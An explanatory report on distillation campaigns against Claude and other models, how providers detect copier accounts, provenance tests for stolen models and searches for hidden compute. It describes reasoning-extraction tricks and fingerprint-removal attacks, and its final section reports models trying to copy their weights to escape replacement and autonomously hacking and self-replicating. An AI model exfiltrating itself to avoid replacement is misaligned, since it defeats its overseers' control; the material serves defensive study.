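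Anthropic alleges that some laboratories collected Claude's answers to questions other people had written. It says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of users' conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off its answers as their own models' work, and saved copies for training. Such traffic is hard to recognise because it comes from real people with ordinary problems and lacks the repetition of a scripted campaign.

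### The campaigns of 2026

In February Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it reported further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gave totals for five of them.

| Disclosed | Laboratory | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | – | over 150,000 |
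| February | Moonshot | – | over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | – | over 13 million |
| September | Alibaba | May–July 2026 | over 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May–July 2026 | over 23 million |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |

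The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, almost twelve times the February total. Copying probably grew, but Anthropic had also improved its detection, and some of the exchanges served other purposes. Zhipu, for example, used Claude mostly to clean up material it had already collected.

Anthropic reports that before GLM-5.3's release, Zhipu's researchers turned public lists of software flaws into hacking exercises, collected solutions from another American company's model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. If this is right, distillation supplied some of GLM-5.3's skill, and better detection might have lengthened the head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders before the model appeared. Nobody has published an estimate of how much longer it might have been.

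Other American accounts describe similar methods. Just Security, a law and policy journal, quotes OpenAI's disclosure to a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect model outputs automatically and hid behind third-party routers. In April a White House memo alleged that campaigns were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, describes an effort to extract hidden reasoning, which the company traced back to the first week of July. The operators extracted the reasoning by manipulating the model, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database.

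The American government made its fullest accusation in September. That month the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), two security agencies and the federal police, issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They recommend that American developers do three things:

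- detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, for instance new accounts that immediately use their full allowance;
- subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, so that the answers are worth less as training data;
- share intelligence, so that model developers, cloud companies and resellers can piece together a campaign spread across all of them.

### From a suspicious prompt to a named laboratory

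Detection usually starts with classifiers, AI models trained to separate suspicious requests from ordinary ones. Anthropic has built some that look for attempts to extract a model's reasoning. A single request rarely shows whether someone is trying to copy a model. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every copying method it lists also has harmless uses. For example, a student may want each step of a proof, and a researcher may want a model to grade essays and explain the marks.

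The number of requests per account can also be misleading. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through a network of 5,380 accounts, according to Anthropic. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, well within what an ordinary user might send. Alibaba's traffic was more conspicuous, peaking at nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

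Investigators look for links between accounts. In DeepSeek's February campaign, accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and were active at coordinated times, as if a program were dividing work among them. Investigators also link accounts through network addresses and the technical data attached to each request.

Linking accounts can reveal a campaign without identifying who is running it. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

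Attribution is harder when copiers share a reseller. Some accounts that Anthropic tied to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Banning the whole network can disrupt several copiers at once, but investigators cannot tell from the network alone who sent a given request.

Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a network before it acts, so that it can ban all of that organisation's accounts together. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI also bans whole networks, amounting to thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week. The effect of bans does not always last. After Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic can also ask suspicious customers to prove their identity, which lets honest customers keep their accounts and forces resellers to find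 a new false identity each time.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Copiers are rare among a large provider's customers, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's 1 million accounts are being used to copy its model, and its detector flags 90 per cent of those accounts and 1 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 900 copying accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 8 per cent of its flags will be correct.

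If π is the share of accounts that are fraudulent, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the false-positive rate, the chance that a flagged account is fraudulent is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

Catching more copiers barely raises the share of flags that are correct. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, only 9 per cent of flags would be correct even if the detector caught every copier. Cutting that rate to 0.1 per cent helps far more. About 47 per cent of flags would then be correct, though 999 honest accounts would still be flagged.

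Judging linked accounts together helps even more. Suppose the provider can sort all its accounts into pairs with the same owner, so that both are honest or both are fraudulent. If the detector's errors are independent, it flags both accounts in only 1 in 10,000 honest pairs, but in 81 per cent of fraudulent pairs. In larger groups, the provider can act even when only some of the accounts look suspicious.

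| Accounts judged | Rule | Fraudulent accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singly | The account looks suspicious | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| In linked pairs | Both look suspicious | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| In linked groups of 20 | At least 5 look suspicious | about 1,000 | about 1 | over 99% |

Real groups will be harder to tell apart than this, because honest accounts can also look suspicious together. A university class may share a payment card and send the same exercise on the same evening. If one in every thousand honest groups of 20 accounts looked suspicious for a harmless reason like this, the provider would flag about 50 honest groups alongside the 50 fraudulent ones, and half its flags would be wrong. Resellers also mix copiers with people who only wanted cheap access to Claude. Those people may be breaking the provider's terms,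 but they are not training a rival model.

### How much the defences stop

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the amount of data harvested by copiers had fallen by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens extracted. A developer can measure only the extraction it detects, so the figure would not reflect any copying that Anthropic missed.

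Developers protect their models partly by changing what customers receive. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and new API accounts can no longer rewrite the conversation before a piece of hidden reasoning, which was a common way of getting the model to reveal it. OpenAI has added a similar rule and now scans the text its models send to other programs for leaked reasoning. O'Shei reports that in one of OpenAI's internal tests, attackers extracted hidden reasoning from earlier prompts 54.0 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra.

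Reducing how much of its reasoning a model leaks may not make a copy much weaker. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers usually test a defence right after distillation, whereas a real copier would go on to reinforcement learning, in which the model improves through practice on tasks with checkable answers. Some defences that looked effective after distillation failed after this extra training. Easily obtained data from commercial models then improved the copy's reasoning as much as full hidden reasoning traces did. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably fails if it leaks enough for a copier to reconstruct the reasoning even approximately. They suggest that defences that judge requests in batches could work better.

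This makes it hard to say what a 90 per cent reduction achieves. A 90 to 99 per cent cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have left between 1.5 million and 15 million. The upper figure is close to the total for all three laboratories in February. Anthropic's September report also mentions that its own distillation experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The safeguards raise the copier's costs, but they may delay a copy without preventing it.

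Copiers can also switch to less protected models. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the protections on those models to be weaker. One company's defences can push copying onto its competitors, so the advisory's call for shared intelligence makes sense. Keeping a model private is more reliable. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use.

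### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. A week later, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). China rejected the charge and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

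Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes AI specialists who called the accusations political and reckless and pointed to the lack of evidence.

Xian's reply leaves out an earlier rollout. By 10 June the programmer Simon Willison had quoted Anthropic's description of the limits on Fable 5 in full on his blog (Willison, 2026), so the gap is at least five weeks. That is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but it could be long enough to collect answers from Fable and use them in the last stage of training. The dates therefore rule out a K3 made entirely from Fable, but the American agencies allege only that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data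 to train it.

Anthropic's September report gives that allegation little support. In the ten-day sample of Moonshot's relayed traffic, the vast majority of requests went to Claude Opus. Zhipu is the only laboratory the report describes as targeting Fable. Moonshot may have obtained Fable's answers in ways the report leaves out, but Anthropic, which had the best view of the traffic, did not publicly confirm the government's most specific claim.

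The advisory has other weaknesses. It says DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models from late 2024 to mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5 as one of the sources, and GPT-5 was released in August 2025, months after R1. Later versions of V3 might explain why GPT-5 is listed, but not the dates. Moonshot's alleged sources include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had made freely available. The agencies list the models Moonshot allegedly used and the purposes it used them for, but do not show the records behind these claims.

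OpenAI was more careful at first. Shortly after K3's launch, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). In September, OpenAI linked part of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

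Outsiders can check very little of this because the evidence is in private logs. Publishing the logs would expose customers and show copiers how to avoid detection. Several companies describe similar methods, so they are unlikely to have made up the campaigns. But they all compete with the laboratories they accuse, and the government that repeats their claims is a rival of China's. An independent auditor with access to the logs could test the attributions without making the logs public. Statistical tests on the suspected copy could add evidence that doesn't depend on the logs.

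Even complete logs would not show how much distillation contributed to K3. Moonshot says on the Kimi website that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and two components that the company designed itself. A copier can't learn how to build such a system from another model's answers, and still needs the chips, the engineering and the long first stage of training. Answers from a stronger model mostly help later, when developers teach a trained model to reason, write code and use tools.

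The AI researcher Nathan Lambert examined the February figures in his newsletter, Interconnects. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. That is a lot of data for fine-tuning. Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used 20 billion tokens. But training on good data from a stronger model sometimes makes the weaker model worse, and reinforcement learning requires a model to generate its own attempts. Lambert concluded that distillation helped these laboratories but was not a crucial factor in their models' abilities.

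His estimate of the scale is now out of date. Under the same assumptions, the September figures come to roughly 2 to 5 trillion tokens, although much of that was never training data. His point about reinforcement learning is also less certain now, because Javaheri and colleagues found that this later training can make rough copies of a model's reasoning more useful. There is now strong evidence that Chinese laboratories collected American models' answers on a large scale, but only weak evidence that this explains most of K3's performance.

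The word "theft" is also disputed. The specialists Shen quotes say that a model's output has no copyright. LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that ordinary answers can hardly be trade secrets when anyone with an account can get them. It thinks the trade secret argument would be stronger if copiers obtained complete hidden reasoning. Anthropic accuses several laboratories of doing this in its September report.

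### What honest users pay

The advisory's second recommendation, to alter answers for suspected copiers, is the riskiest for everyone else. A banned customer knows about the ban and can appeal, but someone who receives a slightly worse answer may put faulty code into a product or a wrong figure into a paper. If a provider applied the method to every account flagged in the example above, about eleven honest customers would get altered answers for each copier. The agencies warn that copiers run sophisticated quality checks to spot such countermeasures. Most honest customers have no reason to run any, so they may be easier to fool.

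Anthropic had already tried something similar with a different group of requests. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it secretly limited the model's help with building frontier AI systems, although its limits on distillation attempts were visible. After a backlash, it apologised for the hidden limits. In the statement, which Willison (2026) also quoted, the company explained that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because users can probe it, while it could target a hidden one narrowly and release it quickly with few false positives. It called this "the wrong tradeoff". It still downgrades some requests, as Fortune (2026) reported, partly because its terms forbid using Claude to build competing systems. Three months later, the American agencies recommended hidden changes to answers as a defence against distillation.

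Visible safeguards also cause problems for legitimate users. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the false-positive rate of Anthropic's October classifiers below 0.1 per cent, but notes that a legitimate customer can still have a request blocked and be charged for it. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent per request and errors were independent, someone who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false flag. Developers who run agents can send that many in an afternoon. Safety researchers are especially at risk of false flags because they often test a model by sending it thousands of near-identical questions about one ability and asking it to explain each answer.

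Hiding the reasoning also reduces safety. O'Shei argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to supervise AI agents, since the reasoning often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders. Without it, a customer may not notice the problem until the agent has deleted something.

A company that searches its traffic for copiers can also end up holding intelligence on its rivals' customers, including foreign governments. While investigating the relayed traffic, Anthropic found live passwords for a Russian government database. It also found surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, uploaded by a user it thought was probably linked to the Chinese army. Those users believed they were talking to DeepSeek or Kimi.

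## Finding and identifying copies that have got out

Once a copy has left its developer's control, the enforcing actor has to find it and show which model it came from. Researchers know far more about identifying copies than about finding them. They can try an identification test on hundreds of public models whose history they know and count the mistakes. They can't check a search for hidden projects this way, because they don't know how many projects it missed.

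If a thief publishes the stolen file unchanged, the developer can easily identify it by comparing it with the original. But copiers often alter the model by fine-tuning it (training it further on new material), merging it with another model (blending the two sets of weights), or compressing it. A provenance test is a statistical test of whether one model derives from another despite such changes.

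### Planted fingerprints

A developer can prepare for theft by training its model to answer a secret trigger with a reply that no unrelated model would give. The model otherwise behaves normally. If the developer suspects that an online service is running a stolen copy, it can send the trigger and check the reply. This test requires only ordinary access to the service, but the developer must have added this fingerprint before the theft.

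Some fingerprints survive changes to the model better than others. *KinGuard* (2026) tested several after fine-tuning on public datasets of up to 52,000 examples. One older design, Chain&Hash, disappeared entirely, and another, IF-SFT, became unreliable. In *DNF* (2026), however, the IF design still worked every time after fine-tuning. The disagreement suggests that whether a fingerprint survives depends on the model and the new training data as well as on the design.

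Merging a copy with another model also dilutes any fingerprint the developer put in it. The fingerprint introduced in *KinGuard* still worked nearly 100 per cent of the time after a merger with a model specialised in mathematics. *ForgetMark* (2026) describes another fingerprint that survives merging but fades as fine-tuning continues.

These tests mostly imitate users who adapt a model for ordinary reasons, but a thief has a motive to remove the fingerprint. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten recent schemes as a thief would and completely bypassed all of them while keeping the model useful. A planted fingerprint can expose a careless copier, but a suspect model that doesn't respond to the trigger may still be a copy.

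### Comparing weights

An examiner who has the suspect's weights file can check whether the model is a copy even without a planted fingerprint. Training begins from random numbers, and traces of that random start survive even long periods of further training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses those traces. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of internal units, and their order comes from the random start. The test pairs every unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. Units in the same position usually pair up if one model derives from the other, while the pairing is random if the two are independent.

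Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 public models built like Meta's Llama 2. These models form 210 pairs, and the test identified all 69 pairs that were related. One of the models was Llemma, whose developers started from Llama 2 and trained it on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5 per cent of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

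Shared training data does not cause false matches in this test, because two models with different random starts count as independent even if their developers used identical data. But a copier can defeat the test with simple changes that leave the model's behaviour intact. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which still recognised copies after such changes and even after the team had retrained whole layers from scratch. It also identified the layers that Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. *SELF* (2025) describes another weight-based test, which still matched a version of Llama 2 after so much fine-tuning that the model's performance had clearly suffered.

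Matching weights do not prove theft, because two developers may have started from the same public model, so the examiner has to know which model each one was built from. Weight comparison cannot detect distillation, because the student model's weights start from different random values. The examiner also needs the weights file, which a thief running a stolen model on private servers will not hand over. Weight comparison is therefore most useful for published models and at sites that inspectors may enter.

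### Tests that use only a model's answers

Anyone who can send questions to a suspect model can compare its answers with the original's. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send both models the same short, random prompts and count how often they produce the same next token. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue in the same way. They then repeat the count between the suspect and control models from other developers. They classify the suspect as derived from the original only if it agrees with the original significantly more often than with every control. In tests on more than 600 public models, 90 to 95 per cent of the models they classified as derived were, and they identified 80 to 90 per cent of all the derived models.

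The statistics behind such a verdict are simple. Suppose unrelated models agree with the original on 20 per cent of 1,000 prompts, and the suspect agrees on 30 per cent. If the suspect were just another unrelated model, its agreement rate would vary by chance with a standard error of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126,

or about 1.3 percentage points. The gap of ten points is then about 7.9 standard errors, and the odds of so large a gap arising by luck are below one in a hundred trillion. If the 20 per cent is itself a measurement from 1,000 prompts, both figures carry some error and the gap is about 5.2 standard errors, which is still far beyond luck.

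The calculation rules out luck, but shared training data could still explain a high rate of agreement. It assumes that every independently developed model would agree with the original on about 20 per cent of prompts. Two developers who train on the same web pages, textbooks and code may end up with models that agree on 30 per cent, although neither copied the other. Sending more prompts would make a false accusation look more certain, because this 10-point gap would be 25 standard errors with 10,000 prompts.

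Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that two small Pythia models, trained separately on two versions of the same text collection, agreed on 79.8 per cent of prompts. A genuine fine-tune of one of them agreed with its parent on only 77.1 per cent. The agreement test would have declared the two independent models related, putting the odds of so much agreement arising by chance at about one in 100,000. Nikolić and colleagues recognise the danger of such false matches and recommend controls that closely resemble the original, such as other French-language coding models when the original is one. This is hard to arrange for frontier models because few developers publish what they trained on.

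### Rare mistakes and training order

One way to identify a copy is to look for mistakes it shares with the original. Models trained on similar data often give the same right answers, but they are less likely to share an unusual wrong one. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) search 3,000 multiple-choice questions for 40 that the original model gets wrong. They keep a question only if the original consistently picks the same wrong option when the options are reordered and prefers it by a clear margin, and if an unrelated model seldom picks it. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B picked the same wrong option as the original on 39 of the 40 questions, while Qwen3-1.7B, a separate model from the same company, did so on 10.

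Across 770 pairs of models, this method caught 87.8 per cent of the related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The related models included fine-tunes, merged models, compressed versions and distilled students. The figure pools all of them, so it does not measure how well the method detects distillation alone.

*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares how two models' answers change when a question contains small typing errors. On the public benchmark LeaFBench, it did best among the tested methods that need no training and use only a model's answers, but it caught only 40.3 per cent of related models at the same false-positive rate. REEF, which reads a model's internal activity, caught 63.4 per cent.

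| Method | Benchmark | Related models caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues' 770 pairs | 87.8% |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues' 770 pairs | 19.4% |
| ZeroPrint | Zhang and colleagues' 770 pairs | 19.4% |
| Han and colleagues | LeaFBench | 40.3% |
| ZeroPrint | LeaFBench | 36.6% |
| REEF (needs internal access) | LeaFBench | 63.4% |

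ZeroPrint, an earlier method that uses only a model's answers, did worse on Zhang and colleagues' pairs than on LeaFBench, so their own method's high score probably does not come from an easy benchmark. Nikolić and colleagues' method scored low because many of the suspects received their questions in a chat format, while the tester had questioned the originals in plain text. When Zhang and colleagues used plain text throughout, the best older method caught 81.6 per cent, against 89.8 per cent for their own. The results from mixed formats are more relevant, because a stolen model will usually be reached through someone's chat interface.

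Copies are rare, so most flags would be wrong, as with suspicious customer accounts. If an enforcing actor screened 100,000 public models and ten were copies of a stolen one, at Zhang and colleagues' error rates it would catch about nine of the copies and wrongly flag about 1,000 unrelated models. It could then rule out nearly all the unrelated models whose weights are published by comparing those weights with the stolen model's. For a model behind a paid service, it would need the owner to hand over the weights. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because the benchmark contains only 672 unrelated pairs, and a rate of 1 per cent amounts to fewer than seven false positives.

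Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Nikolić and colleagues tested their methods against copiers who try to avoid detection. Zhang and colleagues also warn against taking enforcement action based on their scores alone.

Kuditipudi and colleagues address the problem of shared data by testing for the order in which a model saw its training examples. Developers shuffle their training data, and a model retains slightly stronger traces of the examples it saw late in training. The developer measures how much probability the suspect model gives to each training example, and checks whether the later ones score higher. An independent model shows no such pattern, even if its developer used the same data in a different order. Because the order is random, the developer can calculate the exact probability of a false match.

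The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the evidence adds up over millions of tokens. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. In three of the weakest cases, fine-tuning had also made the model much worse at predicting text. The results also suggest that one widely used Pythia model was trained on a different version of the data from the one named in its documentation.

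This test suits a developer that suspects theft of its own model, because it has the training records. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that querying a commercial model costs about $180 at May 2025 prices. Outsiders could not repeat the test unless the developer disclosed at least part of its training order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The test becomes much harder if the developer has only text generated by the suspect model. One version needs several hundred thousand tokens of that text, while another needs only a few hundred but requires the developer to repeat part of the original training several times.

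All these results come from models far smaller than frontier models. The largest model Nikolić and colleagues tested had 4 billion parameters and the largest in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark had 14 billion, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion.

### Traces of distillation

Because a distilled student is only a partial copy, the examiner has to look for a change in the student. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself. They collect text from each candidate teacher and calculate, per token,

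log *P*(text | suspect) − log *P*(text | earlier version).

A high score means the newer version assigns more probability to that teacher's text than the older one did. The teacher whose text gained the most probability is the most likely source.

In controlled experiments with 19 distilled student models, the method identified the correct teacher almost without error. In one set of trials, 32 training examples were enough to leave a recognisable trace. Rawat and colleagues then tested the method on seven public models that other people had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and it picked R1 out of ten candidate teachers every time. But when they gave it only R1's final answers, without the reasoning, accuracy fell to zero.

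Identifying the most likely teacher is easier than deciding whether any distillation took place, because the real teacher may not be on the list. To decide whether distillation took place, the examiner has to set a threshold for how far the top candidate must lead the next. A threshold chosen using the controlled students gave the right answer in 15 of 28 cases involving the public models, barely better than chance. When Rawat and colleagues set it using other students of R1, it gave the right answer in 26 of 28. When the teacher had not been used to set the threshold, the answer was right in 46 of 76 cases. In 5 of 19 trials where the true teacher was missing from the list, the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher.

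Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models of disputed origin. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025, it ranked DeepSeek-R1 clearly first among the possible teachers. The dates are consistent with this, since R1 appeared in January 2025, between the preview of QwQ-32B and the final version. They call these results preliminary. The method assumes a single teacher, but several companies may have distilled one another's models. One member of the team works at OpenAI, which has publicly accused Chinese developers of distillation.

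This kind of test could inform the dispute over Kimi K3. Moonshot has published the weights, so an examiner can calculate the probabilities directly. But customers see only a summary of Claude's reasoning, and the experiment with R1 suggests that the full text matters. Anthropic has that text and could run the test itself, though outsiders would have to trust the result.

A developer can also plant a signal in its model's answers that a student model picks up when trained on them. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a system that nudges the developer's model towards words on a secret list, choosing the nudges a student is most likely to learn. The developer later checks whether a suspect model favours the same words. The paper reports reliable detection, but Rawat and colleagues point to research in which further training often weakened or removed such signals. The method also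 slightly changes the text honest customers receive.

### Searching for hidden projects

To run a provenance test, the enforcing actor first needs a suspected copy to examine. Finding one means searching for undeclared compute, which is AI chips or data centres whose existence or use is hidden from the verifier. Baker, Kulp and colleagues treat this as a separate goal from checking declared sites in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They focus on projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

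A project of that size leaves traces in many places. Satellite images show new buildings, transformers and cooling equipment. Electricity records show a heavy load that hardly varies between day and night. Chip makers and customs offices know who bought which chips, and a buyer who cannot account for them becomes a suspect. Financial records may show payments for rented chips, or an unusually large hardware budget at a small company.

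People leave traces too. A group of specialists may leave their jobs within a few months of each other and stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that research on nuclear fission had vanished from American and British journals, and concluded that the Allies were secretly working on a bomb. Published code can also reveal a secret project if it contains a method that no known laboratory has described.

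An AI system could combine these records on a scale that human analysts could not. It could read company registers and job advertisements in every language, match names and addresses across them, and look at each new satellite image of tens of thousands of sites. It would then rank the sites for human investigators. The arithmetic for combining clues is

odds after = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × …,

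where each *L* is how many times more common a clue is at hidden data centres than elsewhere. Suppose one large industrial building in 10,000 conceals a data centre, and each clue is ten times more common at those that do. Three clues raise the probability to about 9 per cent, and a fourth raises it to about 50 per cent. That would justify a closer look, but not an accusation.

The multiplication works only if the clues are independent. A cryptocurrency mine also has a steady electrical load, heavy cooling and crates of imported electronics. If those three clues always appear together, they provide no more evidence than one of them alone, and the probability stays near 0.1 per cent. A search that treated them as independent would send inspectors to many cryptocurrency mines. A state can also hide a data centre inside an existing factory or military base, where high electricity use is expected.

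Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements to other methods. For hidden sites, they rely more on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. These methods need little new technology, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### Scher's catalogue

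In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check compliance with a ban on research that makes frontier AI more capable. He lists 28 candidate mechanisms, some of which are not ready for use: eight for uncovering covert projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking how declared chips are used, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

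Scher puts whistleblowers first among the mechanisms for detecting covert projects. His model for rewarding them is an American programme under which people who report financial crimes receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. His other options include interviews, international search warrants, sting operations and lie detectors, though he notes that scientists have not found lie detectors reliable for screening. The treaty banning chemical weapons already lets inspectors demand short-notice access to any site in a member state, but no government has used that right.

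Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. He roughly estimates that only tens of thousands of people worldwide can do frontier research, so an intelligence agency could plausibly keep track of many of them, although such monitoring could easily turn into political surveillance. The small number of researchers may not help for long, because once AI systems can do the research themselves, a covert project will need chips but hardly any people, and so will have fewer potential whistleblowers.

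A small project may not be detectable from its chips either. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations took less computing capacity than eight H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. In total computation, the dividing line is about 10²¹ operations, a 66,000th of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-5. Scher calls a cluster of eight H100s "effectively undetectable". He knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters, though he did not study the question in detail.

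A rough estimate of electricity use shows why. Suppose each chip draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, and sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Task | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Developing about half of the innovations Barnett studied | fewer than 8 | up to 10 kilowatts |
| Running one instance of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 16 | about 20 kilowatts |
| Training a model on GPT-5's scale in 90 days | about 21,000 | about 27 megawatts |

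Eight chips in an office use about 10 kilowatts, as much as an electric shower, so neither a satellite nor an electricity company would notice them. A site drawing 27 megawatts, however, needs a substantial grid connection.

A covert team could not build a frontier model through small experiments alone. Scher points out that many ideas that work on a few chips fail on thousands, so the team would eventually need a bigger cluster. Because it might try to rent one that inspectors already monitor, he proposes reviewing the code of large training runs there for undeclared methods. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that known research does not explain. Neither check would catch a project that ran entirely on its own hidden chips.

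Someone with a stolen model needs only enough chips to run it. Scher notes that because running a model takes so few chips, monitoring how models are used would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters. The search is therefore best at finding independent development, which involves no copying, and worst at finding a stolen model in private use.

Detection can limit how widely a copy is used, because a service with thousands of customers needs enough chips to attract notice, and an investigator can open an account and run a provenance test. But a group that wants help with a single biological weapon may need only one instance, and would have no reason to let anyone else use it.

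### AI systems that copy themselves

An AI system that escaped by copying itself would pose the same search problem, but there would be no human thief to look for. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes a system's tendency to try this from its ability to succeed. On the tendency, it cites 2024 research in which frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning they would be replaced.

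RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, is the main earlier test of AI models' ability to self-replicate. It covers four skills: obtaining money and other resources, getting weights out of a secured system, setting up on new hardware, and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded.

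RepliBench scored each skill separately, which can make escape look easier than it is. If a system had a 50 per cent chance of completing each of four necessary steps, and the steps were independent, it would complete all four about 6 per cent of the time. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost two years old, and models have become much better at hacking since its release.

According to the 2026 paper, earlier research had not tested breaking into a computer and installing a copy there as one continuous task, or shown a copy going on to do the same to another computer. The paper's main finding is that language models can hack and replicate on their own. This makes RepliBench's separate scores less reassuring, although success in a test does not show that a copy could survive for long against defenders who are looking for it.

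Investigators would start by looking for signs of the resources that an escaped copy needs to keep running. A copy of a large model has to move terabytes of data and then occupy a group of powerful chips almost continuously. If it rents the chips, the rental is charged to somebody's account, so cloud companies could look for customers whom no real person can vouch for. If it takes over other people's machines, the owners may notice that their chips are busy when they should be idle. Investigators could also look for the same software reappearing elsewhere soon after a shutdown, and use a provenance test to establish which model they had found.

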